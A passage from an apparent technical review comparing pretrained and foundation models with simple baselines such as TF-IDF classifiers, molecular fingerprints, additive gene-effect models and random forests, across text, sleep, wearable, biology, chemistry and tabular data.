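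The measured benefit of ultrasound-specific pretraining also depends on the comparison model. In *Automated Classification of First-Trimester Fetal Heart Views Using Ultrasound-Specific Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), the ultrasound model USF-MAE was more accurate than a transformer pretrained on ImageNet. In the broader *UltraBench 2* (2026), however, USF-MAE performed worse than DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, which was released before USF-MAE and trained on general images. Comparing an ultrasound model only with an ImageNet network may therefore overstate the benefit of the specialised data.

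### Three ways to classify text

Suppose a company wants to sort customers' messages by topic. It can describe the topics in a prompt to a large language model (LLM), perhaps with a few examples. It can fine-tune a smaller *encoder*, a network such as BERT that turns text into features. Or it can count the words in each message and train a linear classifier, which learns a weight for each word. The counts are usually scaled with TF-IDF, which reduces the influence of words found in most messages.

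The word-count classifier is the only one of these methods that uses no pretraining, so it is the supervised baseline. Papers often present a fine-tuned encoder as the small, traditional alternative to an LLM. When the encoder wins, the result favours fine-tuning over prompting, but it is not evidence against pretraining, because the encoder is pretrained too.

### Pretrained encoders against word counts

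*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares learning curves for a pretrained encoder called Laya and a TF-IDF classifier on the same LLM-labelled texts. With about 140 labelled texts, spread over several tasks, Laya led by 21.1 percentage points. With all 2,800 or so, it led by 0.9 points (95% interval −1.5 to 3.4). The next table shows how many texts the TF-IDF classifier needed to match Laya.

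| Texts for Laya | Laya's accuracy | Texts for the word-count classifier | Label-efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 281 | 74.6% | 752 | 0.37 |
| 1,413 | 84.8% | 2,062 | 0.69 |

This fits the simple theory, and the advantage was almost gone by about 2,100 texts. On a multilingual task, the word-count classifier overtook Laya.

The same encoder did worse than TF-IDF classifiers in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), where a fine-tuned Laya scored 84.2% on six tasks and the classifiers scored 89.9%. But each classifier was trained on its own task, while a single Laya model handled all six. *Sirius-Tiamat* cautions that the result reveals little about how Laya would perform if fine-tuned for the tasks where it trailed most.

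With tens of thousands of labels, pretrained encoders keep a small lead over word-count classifiers. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) used 33,486 labelled support tickets in eight categories. DistilBERT reached 87.7% accuracy and the best word-count classifier 86.3%. In *Baszta* (2026), a study of harmful Polish text, an encoder scored 0.911 and a word-count classifier 0.868 (averaged over the categories). On text from a different source, the scores fell to 0.496 and 0.462, and the encoder's lead was no larger.

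Classifiers based on word counts do worst when the classes differ subtly. In *Large Language Models For Text Classification* (2025), naive Bayes and a support vector machine beat most of the LLMs on a two-class task but were among the worst models on a three-class task.

### Prompting against fine-tuning

Prompting can work without labels, so it is hard to beat when labels are very few. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter LLM, given labelled examples in its prompt, with two fine-tuning methods, LoRA and SetFit (which fine-tunes a small sentence encoder). On two collections of short texts, the LLM won by a wide margin with two or three examples per class. With more examples, its advantage shrank or reversed.

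The crossover can come much later when the zero-shot model was built for the task. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) compared OpenAI's model for finding personal data in text with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder fine-tuned on increasing numbers of examples. The metric was *span F1*, the F1 score for the stretches of text that a model marks.

| Text | Privacy Filter, no training | XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Crossover |
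|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.620 | 0.756 with 100 examples | 100 or fewer |
| German | 0.601 | 0.828 with 100 examples | 100 or fewer |
| Spanish | 0.645 | 0.760 with 100 examples | 100 or fewer |
| English, synthetic | not given here | ahead from about 500 examples | about 500 |
| Medical, English | 0.464 | 0.444 with 500 examples, 0.473 with 1,000 | between 500 and 1,000 |

The medical crossover is uncertain because the encoder led by only 0.009 at 1,000 examples, and training on the full dataset raised its score by only another 0.004. These results also come from the easier version of the task, in which the model only had to decide whether something was personal data. When the encoder also had to name one of 17 types, it did much worse with 100 examples, or about six per type.

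Fine-tuning results vary a lot from run to run when data are scarce. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) compared ways of classifying why scientists cite a paper. On one dataset, the fine-tuned SPECTER encoder scored between 0.639 and 0.757 across five random seeds, while the best prompted LLM scored 0.617. Fine-tuning won with every seed, but its lead ranged from 0.022 to 0.140, so a single run could have been misleading. Freezing the encoder and training a small classifier on top did not reliably beat the prompted LLM.

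In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) made the broadest recent comparison, replacing the models from 24 language-processing papers with Jev, a *typed decision model*. Such a model takes a text and a question with fixed answers, and returns a probability for each answer without any training by the user. With a prompt alone, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. It did so on only 4 of the 38 test sets where the published method had been trained on the paper's labels.

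They then allowed 500 training labels, plus validation labels, on 13 tasks and measured how much of the gap between Jev and the published method each approach closed. In the median case, a fine-tuned encoder closed 59% of the gap, using the labels to improve Jev's questions and correct its probabilities closed 72%, and fine-tuning an open LLM of 27 billion parameters with LoRA closed 97%. Fine-tuning the much larger pretrained model worked best, so size seems to help more in this field than it did for ECGs.

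Prompted models can also look worse than they are because they receive less information. On the IT tickets, the best prompted LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached only 47.7%. Its prompt contained the category names and at most 24 examples, without definitions, whereas DistilBERT had learned how the company sorts tickets from 33,486 examples. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* also makes this point and limits its conclusion to these conditions. In *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026), prompted LLMs came much closer to conventional classifiers, especially with a few labelled examples in the prompt. The paper recommends choosing examples similar to the text being classified.

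### Running costs

Labelling data is a one-off cost, whereas prompting an LLM costs money on every request. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared the cost per million requests of fine-tuned encoders and prompted LLMs on DBPedia, a task of sorting encyclopedia entries. The encoders cost $7.03 to $10.90, while GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 cost $463 to $2,702. Prompting with examples made GPT-4o's average input four times as long and still didn't outperform the best encoder.

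If 500 labels cost $500, fine-tuning an encoder at those prices recovers the cost of the labels after 190,000 to 1.1 million requests. Newer services make this break-even point much higher. At Jev's median price in Šuppa and Kopčan's tests, $0.05 per 1,000 items, it would be about 12 million requests. These figures are rough because the tasks and text lengths differ. A company with a few thousand messages a month would save money by prompting, provided the accuracy is good enough.

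Speed can matter more than price when software must answer immediately. *Train After You Measure* (2026) fine-tuned two typed decision models, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, on one user's labels. They took a median of 306 and 1,681 milliseconds per question, respectively, on a modest graphics processor, against 0.7 milliseconds for a simple baseline. The baseline was also more accurate on three on/off questions at every label budget. On another question, however, it never predicted the rare classes "offer" and "spam".

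### Why pretraining does well here

In theory, pretraining helps only if the pretraining data vary in the same ways as the target data and contain what the target task needs. Text and photographs come closer to meeting these conditions than most other kinds of data. Customer messages use words and grammar that appear millions of times in a language model's pretraining data, and the web is full of photographs of birds and flowers. For text, even the class names appear in the pretraining data, so a language model can sort messages into classes such as refunds and complaints without any labelled examples.

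Šuppa and Kopčan found that Jev did best on plain labels with self-explanatory names. It scored below the published method on 34 test sets, and they attributed 18 of these lower scores mainly to a rule that the annotators followed but that isn't stated in the label's name. In one collection of hateful posts, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators had given it to 150. A model can't learn such a rule from general text, so it needs labels or written instructions. Stating the rules in the question raised scores by 2.5 points on average, a small part of the gain from fully optimised questions.

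Having many classes causes a similar difficulty. Jev matched the published method on five of six two-class test sets, but on none of the five with more than 300 classes. Distance from the pretraining data also matters. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* recommends against using the untrained model for languages in non-Latin scripts, and in the retinal study, ImageNet features beyond the lowest layers were of little use.

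The same closeness makes data overlap a particular risk on public benchmarks, because pretraining sets for text and images come largely from the web, where many benchmarks are also available. The word-count classifier is the only text method here that cannot have benefited from overlap, so its deficit on a public benchmark may overstate how much pretraining would help on a company's private messages.

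## Results for body signals, biology, chemistry and tables

The web supplies text and photographs for pretraining that resemble the data in almost any language or image task, but there is no comparable supply of headband sleep recordings, measurements of cells with a gene switched off, or company spreadsheets. Developers in these fields have to decide which data are similar enough to pretrain on, and their models' results vary more than those of language models. Much of the variation depends on how closely the pretraining data resembled the task, whether researchers tuned the baseline, and how many labels the models received.

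### Sleep recorded with a headband

Sleep specialists divide a night's recording into 30-second stretches and assign each to one of five stages, such as deep sleep. Labelling an eight-hour recording takes up to two hours, and specialists typically agree on 80–85% of the stretches. *A Systematic Evaluation of Self-Supervised Learning for Label-Efficient Sleep Staging* (Estevan, Sierra-Torralba and colleagues, 2025) tested whether unlabelled recordings can replace some of this labelling.

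One study used 128 labelled nights from healthy adults, who slept in a laboratory wearing a headband with two forehead electrodes. It also used 239 unlabelled nights that people over 60 had recorded at home with the same headband. The researchers trained a small custom convolutional network from random weights, then repeated the training after pretraining the first part of the network on the home recordings with each of seven self-supervised methods. One of these, SimCLR, alters each stretch of a recording in two random ways, for instance by adding noise or shifting it in time, and trains the network to represent the two versions alike and other stretches differently.

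This is a matched comparison because the architecture and labels stayed the same. The researchers also ran a practical comparison, in which a released foundation model replaced the first part of their network. They tried two general brain-wave models, LaBraM and CBraMod, and SleepFM, which was pretrained on a very large collection of sleep recordings from several kinds of sensor.

With 7.5% of the labelled nights, or about ten, the best self-supervised method raised accuracy from 72.1% to 80.2%, just inside the range of agreement between specialists. Scores at that training-set size had standard deviations of 4 to 6 points. A second experiment gives steadier results because it used the same 64 test nights at every training-set size. The table gives its accuracies in per cent. The night counts are rounded and include the validation nights.

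| Labelled nights | From scratch | SimCLR on home recordings | LaBraM | CBraMod | SleepFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.4 | 70.1 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 64.1 |
| 3 | 69.4 | 76.2 | 68.5 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
| 6 | 74.5 | 79.8 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 66.4 |
| 13 | 78.6 | 82.5 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 68.8 |
| 26 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 76.1 |
| 64 | 85.0 | 86.1 | 83.3 | 84.4 | 80.4 |

SimCLR with 13 nights matched the from-scratch network with 26, a label-efficiency ratio of 0.5. Interpolating between the rows gives about 0.4 at 3 nights and 0.7 at 26, so the ratio rises with more labels, much as it did for heart recordings. Even six nights contain nearly 6,000 labelled stretches, though these come from only six people.

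The released models beat the from-scratch network only at 2 nights, and by less than a point. SleepFM did worst from 3 nights onwards, although it was pretrained on sleep recordings. Estevan and colleagues suggest that a model built for several sensors at once may transfer poorly to two forehead electrodes. Another possible cause is the single learning rate of 0.0001 used for fine-tuning. In the ECG benchmark, two pretrained models learned nothing until their early layers got lower rates, so these results may underestimate SleepFM.

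A third experiment tested how closely the unlabelled data had to match the labelled data. With about ten labelled nights, the network scored 78.4% after pretraining on other nights from the laboratory, 79.4% after pretraining on the same quantity of home recordings, and 69.5% when trained from scratch. The sleepers' age and the noisier home setting evidently mattered little as long as the headband was the same. The pretraining method did matter, because BYOL, which trains the network to match two altered versions of the same stretch of recording without contrasting them with other stretches, scored about 67%, below the network trained from scratch.

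The framework ran on a computer with one consumer graphics card. A clinic with an archive of unlabelled ECGs from its own machines could try the same approach as an alternative to downloading a foundation model or training from scratch.

### Movement sensors

The movement-sensor benchmark by Bräuer and colleagues used only released pretrained models. It compared four of them with four networks trained from scratch, on 19 tasks from ten datasets of 8 to 51 people each. One experiment tested how well the models work with sensors on different parts of the body. Fifteen people had worn sensors in seven places during activities such as walking, climbing and sitting, and the researchers fine-tuned or trained every model separately for each place. The table gives the AUROC of the best pretrained model and the best network trained from scratch.

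| Sensor position | Best foundation model | Best network from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 0.963 (ElderNet) | 0.898 (XResNet1D) |
| Thigh | 0.970 (ElderNet) | 0.933 (XResNet1D) |
| Head | 0.962 (ElderNet) | 0.926 (S4) |
| Shin | 0.983 (ElderNet) | 0.970 (S4) |
| Upper arm | 0.965 (NormWear) | 0.957 (XResNet1D) |
| Waist | 0.978 (UniMTS) | 0.979 (S4) |
| Chest | 0.985 (UniMTS) | 0.987 (S4) |

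Foundation models scored highest at five of the seven positions. The largest lead, 0.065, was at the wrist, where the people in ElderNet's pretraining data wore their sensors. Someone choosing a single model in advance would still do well with ElderNet, which averaged 0.969 over the seven positions. Oxford SSL, also pretrained on wrist data, averaged 0.958, and XResNet1D, the best of the networks trained from scratch, averaged 0.942. NormWear and UniMTS, pretrained on richer or different signals, averaged 0.934 and 0.936, no better than the networks trained from scratch.

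The researchers split the 15 participants into ten groups and kept one group for testing, so each score comes from only one or two people. They computed the confidence intervals by resampling the test windows, so the intervals don't measure how much the result would change with different people.

After fine-tuning, the two models with wrist pretraining, Oxford SSL and ElderNet, also had the best median ranks on activity recognition and stress detection, and Oxford SSL led on falls. Inception1D, with fewer than half a million parameters, was best at estimating age, weight and height. No model could recognise sleep stages from movement alone (AUROCs were between 0.524 and 0.621), so the rankings on that task mean little.

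Every model used the same training settings, with no hyperparameter search. This may have hurt both the pretrained and the supervised models. The harm seems clearest for UniMTS, which ranked first on activity recognition with its weights frozen but last after fine-tuning.

A much larger study of the same kind of data found bigger gains. In *Inertia-1*, Xu, Anand and colleagues (2026) pretrained networks on wrist recordings from 14,000 people in NHANES, an American health survey, and compared them with a transformer and a convolutional network trained from scratch. The published gains in AUROC were 4.0 points for activity recognition, 16.4 for detecting freezing of gait (moments when people with Parkinson's disease suddenly can't step forward) and 19.7 for predicting disease.

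Those gains are the difference between the best of eight pretrained models on each task and the better of the two from-scratch networks. Picking the best of eight by test score favours pretraining. Subtracting the reported gap between the best and median pretrained models leaves gains of roughly 1.5, 5 and 10 points. On one dataset for freezing of gait, the convolutional network trained from scratch scored 80.5 and beat seven of the eight pretrained models. On two activity datasets, the transformer trained from scratch beat all eight.

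The disease gains have a different weakness, because the baselines hardly learned anything. The two from-scratch networks scored 45.4 and 53.7 at recognising Parkinson's disease, and 38.3 and 54.0 at predicting sleep problems, where guessing gives 50. Pretraining that reaches 75 is useful to someone who has only these options. But age alone predicts many diseases, and a comparison with these two networks doesn't show how much the movement recordings add to a short questionnaire.

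### A week of data from a watch

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did include such a check in *WavesFM*. Their model reads a week of signals from a wearable device's motion sensor and from a light sensor that follows the pulse. A week of one signal at 100 measurements per second is about 60 million numbers, so they pretrained the model in two stages. The first network learned to summarise 15-second segments by recognising which segments came from the same person. The second took these summaries, averaged over five minutes, and learned to fill in missing parts of a week. The first stage used 6.8 million hours of recordings from 324,000 people.

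They then fitted a regularised linear probe for each of 58 yes-or-no questions about a separate group of people, such as whether someone smokes, takes a certain medicine or has diabetes. With all the labels, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.757 on the health conditions, compared with 0.696 for a model given only a person's age, sex and body-mass index. On some conditions, this simpler model did better than the probes, which used a week of recordings. It scored 0.741 against 0.718 for cancer and 0.804 against 0.767 for osteoporosis.

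The comparison with supervised models used 10% of the training labels, from about 1,000 people. It covered 55 questions and excluded three that had too few positive cases left.

| Method, 10% of the labels | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.658 |
| Weighted average | 0.661 |
| Cross-attention | 0.667 |
| WavesFM with a linear probe | 0.719 |

WavesFM won on 45 of the 55. Cao and colleagues report the supervised models at only this one training-set size, so we can't tell whether training on 5,000 people would let those models catch up, or how many people they would need.

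The three supervised models also weren't trained entirely from scratch, because they took the summaries from the pretrained first stage as input and learned from the labels how to combine a week of them. The result therefore measures the value of pretraining the second stage but not the first, which probably matters more. With all the labels, a linear probe on the plain average of the first-stage summaries reached 0.750 over all 58 questions, against 0.767 for the full model. This average is the obvious baseline for 1,000 people because only a linear classifier has to be trained, but the table of supervised models doesn't include it.

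Results on some questions are also very noisy at this size, because the reduced training set had only 9 people who took antiplatelet drugs and 12 who had a heart-valve disease. On these two questions, a released model for pulse signals beat WavesFM, which won 49 of 55 questions against three such models. Cao and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as a test of architecture, because the released models were pretrained on data from other sources. A model pretrained and tested on similar devices has an advantage that a hospital with different equipment wouldn't get.

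### Predicting what happens when a gene is switched off

In cell biology, the pretrained models did worse than methods with hardly any parameters. In a *perturbation* experiment, biologists switch a gene off or turn it up, then measure the activity of thousands of other genes in each cell. There are too many pairs of genes to test them all, so a model that could predict the outcome would save a lot of laboratory work. Several groups have pretrained foundation models on single-cell measurements for this purpose.

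*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep networks with deliberately simple baselines. The first test was to predict the effect of changing two genes together, when the training data included each change by itself. The baseline for this test adds the two separate effects. If changing gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units and changing gene B lowers it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5. It has no weights to train and can't predict interactions between A and B, which are what biologists most want to find. The deep models could learn about interactions but still predicted less accurately, so any benefit from what they learned was smaller than the errors they introduced.

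The second test used genes that no training experiment had changed. The baseline predicts the average outcome of the training experiments for every gene. The study's preprint, *Deep learning-based predictions of gene perturbation effects*, reports that the deep models did no better than this baseline.

Tuning can't explain much here, because the baselines have nothing to tune and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained models for the task. The small number of independent examples is a more likely handicap. The data on gene pairs contain 81,143 cells from only 225 experimental conditions, and thousands of cells from one condition can't show the effect of a different gene pair.

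The preprint offers a further explanation. The pretraining data were observational, so they contained information about what cells look like but not about how they respond to a change. To test this, the researchers pretrained a simple linear model on a different perturbation dataset, and it reliably beat all the other models. So pretraining did help a linear model in this field once the data contained the kind of event the model had to predict.

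*PerturBench* (2024), a benchmark of perturbation models, criticises Ahlmann-Eltze's group and several others for judging models only by mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and measurement. The criticism is reasonable because most genes barely respond to a given perturbation. A model that predicts almost no response is therefore nearly right for most genes and has a low average error, while a model that finds the few affected genes gets little credit.

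The published version of the study partly answers this. It adds a measure of how well the predicted changes correlate with the real ones, varies the number of genes scored, and tests how well each model identifies the pairs that interact. The conclusion in its title stayed the same. One problem with scoring only the genes that changed most is that someone making a real prediction doesn't yet know which genes those are. In slides for an industry workshop, Huber, Anders and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) add that this choice leaves out all the negative examples, so it can't penalise false alarms. They also question whether perfecting the metric is the best use of effort, and suggest predicting things that matter directly, such as how fast cells multiply or how strongly they contract.

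Newer work takes the simple baselines seriously but doesn't settle the matter. Valence Labs acknowledges on the page for *TxPert*, its model that uses known biochemical relationships, that earlier deep models sometimes did worse than even untrained baselines. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen (2026) use a simpler version of the task, in which a model predicts only whether a gene's activity changes, or in which direction. They add two more baselines on data from four cell lines. One predicts each gene's most common outcome in the training experiments. The other copies the outcome of the most similar training cases. A new perturbation model needs to beat the first of these before its developers can say it has learned anything specific to the gene that was changed.

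### Molecules and fingerprints

Chemistry also has a strong, simple baseline, the *molecular fingerprint*, which describes a molecule by the small structures it contains. The most common one, ECFP, records the pattern of atoms and bonds around each atom, out to a fixed distance. A formula converts each pattern into a position in a fixed-length list, and the count version stores how often each position comes up. Nothing in this process is learned. A standard classifier can then be trained on the lists to predict, say, whether a molecule is toxic.

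*Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models for Molecular Representation Learning* (Praski, Adamczyk and Czech, 2025) compared 24 pretrained neural networks with ECFP and three other fingerprints on 25 classification datasets. Some of the networks take a molecule as input in the form of a graph of atoms, and others as a string of text. To imitate the search for new drugs, the researchers split the data so that the test molecules had different core structures from the training molecules.

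Only one of the 24 networks, CheMeleon, ranked above ECFP. The researchers then compared the two on further datasets and found no clear advantage for either. They recommend trying both.

This study gave the baseline a fairer chance than any other in this section. The researchers froze every network, then fitted and tuned the same three simple classifiers in the same way on the networks' outputs and on the fingerprints. Where a network came in several versions, they used the one that had done best in the ranking itself, which favours the networks, but the fingerprints still kept their lead.

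Freezing may have made the networks perform worse, since some pretrained ECG models were poor when frozen and good after fine-tuning. Praski and colleagues chose freezing partly because many chemical datasets are so small that a large network quickly overfits when fine-tuned. Their result therefore applies when labels are few, and it leaves open whether fine-tuned networks do better on larger datasets.

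The pretraining data seemed suitable, since they were molecules, often in enormous numbers, but most of the networks learned to restore hidden atoms or pieces of text, or to match two views of the same molecule. Knowing which atoms are likely to sit next to each other may not help much in predicting whether a molecule is toxic. CheMeleon learned to predict many chemical descriptors, which are properties that chemists compute from a molecule's structure and already use for this kind of prediction. Its pretraining task was therefore close to the eventual one, even though a computer program could supply all the labels.

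Something similar has happened with animal sounds. In *Perch 2.0*, van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) pretrained a network of 12 million parameters mainly to identify the species in about 1.5 million recordings, mostly of birds. They also tried several self-supervised methods, but none consistently beat pretraining on the species labels. The network's features outperformed specialised marine models on sounds from marine animals, although its pretraining data included almost no marine recordings. Training a network to distinguish thousands of similar calls seems to help it distinguish other calls, including ones that sound quite different.

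### Tables

Tables are the hardest case for pretraining because two tables may have nothing in common except that they contain numbers, such as blood pressures in one and house prices in the other. Methods based on decision trees have long done well on tables. One of them, the *random forest*, averages the predictions of many trees, each trained on a random part of the data.

One way around the problem is to pretrain on the table itself, using its unlabelled rows. Mazrouei did this for 14 public datasets, hiding 30% of the entries and training a small network to restore them, then training it on the few labelled rows. The matched baseline was the same network trained from scratch.

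The pretrained network's average AUROC was higher by 0.0074 with 5% of the labels and by 0.0055 with 10%, but lower by 0.0028 with 20%. None of these differences was statistically significant. A single dataset about metal annealing produced most of the gain at 5%, which falls to 0.0012 without it. Repeating the pretraining with a different random start changed the score on a dataset by 0.004 to 0.015, so the average gain is no larger than this variation.

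The gain shrinks as the simple theory predicts. The data are as close to the task as they could be, but there are probably too few of them. On eight of the 14 datasets, the model got only 50 to 150 weight updates in 50 passes through the rows, in batches of 256. Each of those datasets must therefore have had fewer than about 1,000 training rows, and 5% of those is at most 50 labels. By comparison, ECG-JEPA, a pretrained heart model, learned from 174,000 recordings.

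Other methods were close behind or ahead when 10% of the rows had labels.

| Method | Average AUROC, 10% of the labels |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.902 |
| Pretrained network | 0.895 |
| Same network from scratch | 0.890 |
| LightGBM | 0.888 |
| XGBoost | 0.882 |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 |

Mazrouei tuned none of these models. LightGBM and XGBoost, which build trees one after another so that each corrects the last, are sensitive to their settings. They can also handle missing entries themselves, but Mazrouei filled those entries with column averages first. Logistic regression received columns on very different scales, and on one dataset it ranked the cases worse than chance. The random forest performed best despite the same handicaps, but that result comes from one draw of the labels.

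In tables, pretraining may instead help a network handle missing entries. When Mazrouei blanked out 30% of the entries in the test rows, the pretrained network's lead grew to 0.0245. This isn't significant after correcting for the number of tests. The network trained from scratch had also been trained without blanks, and hiding entries at random while training it on the labels might give the same protection without pretraining.

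TabPFN and its successors avoid the shortage of rows by learning from artificial tables. A program invents a rule that links some columns to an answer, fills a table according to the rule and hides some of the answers. A transformer then learns to predict the hidden answers from the table's labelled rows. After training on a great many such tables, each with a different rule, it can take a user's labelled rows as input and predict the answers for the other rows with no further training. The model has learned about small tables in general rather than the user's kind of data, so its pretraining helps to the extent that real tables follow rules like the invented ones.

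Tabular foundation models should work best on small datasets, partly because the whole training set has to fit in the input. But in the study of crowds on the Hajj and Umrah pilgrimages, a linear or tree-based method usually beat them at both the smallest and largest training-set sizes. Because tree-based models are so sensitive to tuning, a win over LightGBM or XGBoost at default settings, like the small one in Mazrouei's table, is weak evidence for the foundation models.

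### What the wins have in common

The table sets the studies side by side. The fourth column counts independent cases, such as people or experiments, where the study allows it.

| Study | How close was pretraining to the task? | Was the baseline tuned? | Labelled cases | Result for pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estevan and colleagues, own pretraining | Same headband, also sleep | No, fixed settings | 2–64 nights | Ahead, most with few nights |
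| Estevan and colleagues, released models | Other sensors or other uses | No, fixed settings | 2–64 nights | Level or behind |
| Bräuer and colleagues | Same sensor type for two of four models | No, one recipe for all | 8–51 people per dataset | Those two often ahead |
| Cao and colleagues | Same kind of device | Baselines used pretrained features | About 1,000 people | Ahead on 45 of 55 questions |
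| Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues | Ordinary cells, no perturbations | Nothing to tune | Up to 225 conditions | Behind |
| Praski and colleagues | Molecules, but mostly unrelated questions | Yes, same as the networks | 25 datasets, several small | One of 24 networks level or ahead |
| Mazrouei | Same table | No | 50 or fewer at 5% in most tables | No clear difference |

The closeness of the pretraining data to the target task fits the results better than the size of the pretraining set does. Home recordings from 239 nights helped the sleep network more than SleepFM's huge collection, and one extra perturbation dataset helped a linear model more than the foundation models' large collections of ordinary cells. The rival models also differed in design, so neither comparison completely isolates the effect of the data. The results for tabular data show that closeness isn't enough. There also have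 to be many more unlabelled cases than labelled ones, and the unlabelled cases have to contain information that a model wouldn't learn from the labelled ones alone.

It also matters how the pretraining data resemble the target data. SleepFM was pretrained on sleep data, but from different sensors than the target task used. Molecular networks were pretrained on molecules, but most learned a task that was a poor match for the target task. A developer can check the subject and sensors in a model's description, but often has to test the model on labelled data to find out whether its pretraining task was suitable.

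The column on tuning is less reassuring, because only one study tuned both sides alike, and pretraining had almost no advantage there. The baselines that did best against pretrained models needed little or no tuning: fingerprints, sums of separate effects, a random forest, and in a few cases a person's age, sex and body-mass index. Networks trained from scratch with one fixed recipe are much easier to beat. Tuning changed the ranking for imagined hand movements and satellite images, and could well do so for movement sensors too.

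Only the sleep and table studies trained the models on several amounts of labelled data. In both, the advantage of pretraining was largest with few labels and shrank as more were added. Heart recordings showed the same pattern, but the large brain-wave benchmark did not. The gains for watches and movement sensors were each measured at a single training-set size, so we don't yet know how many people's data a supervised model would need to catch up.
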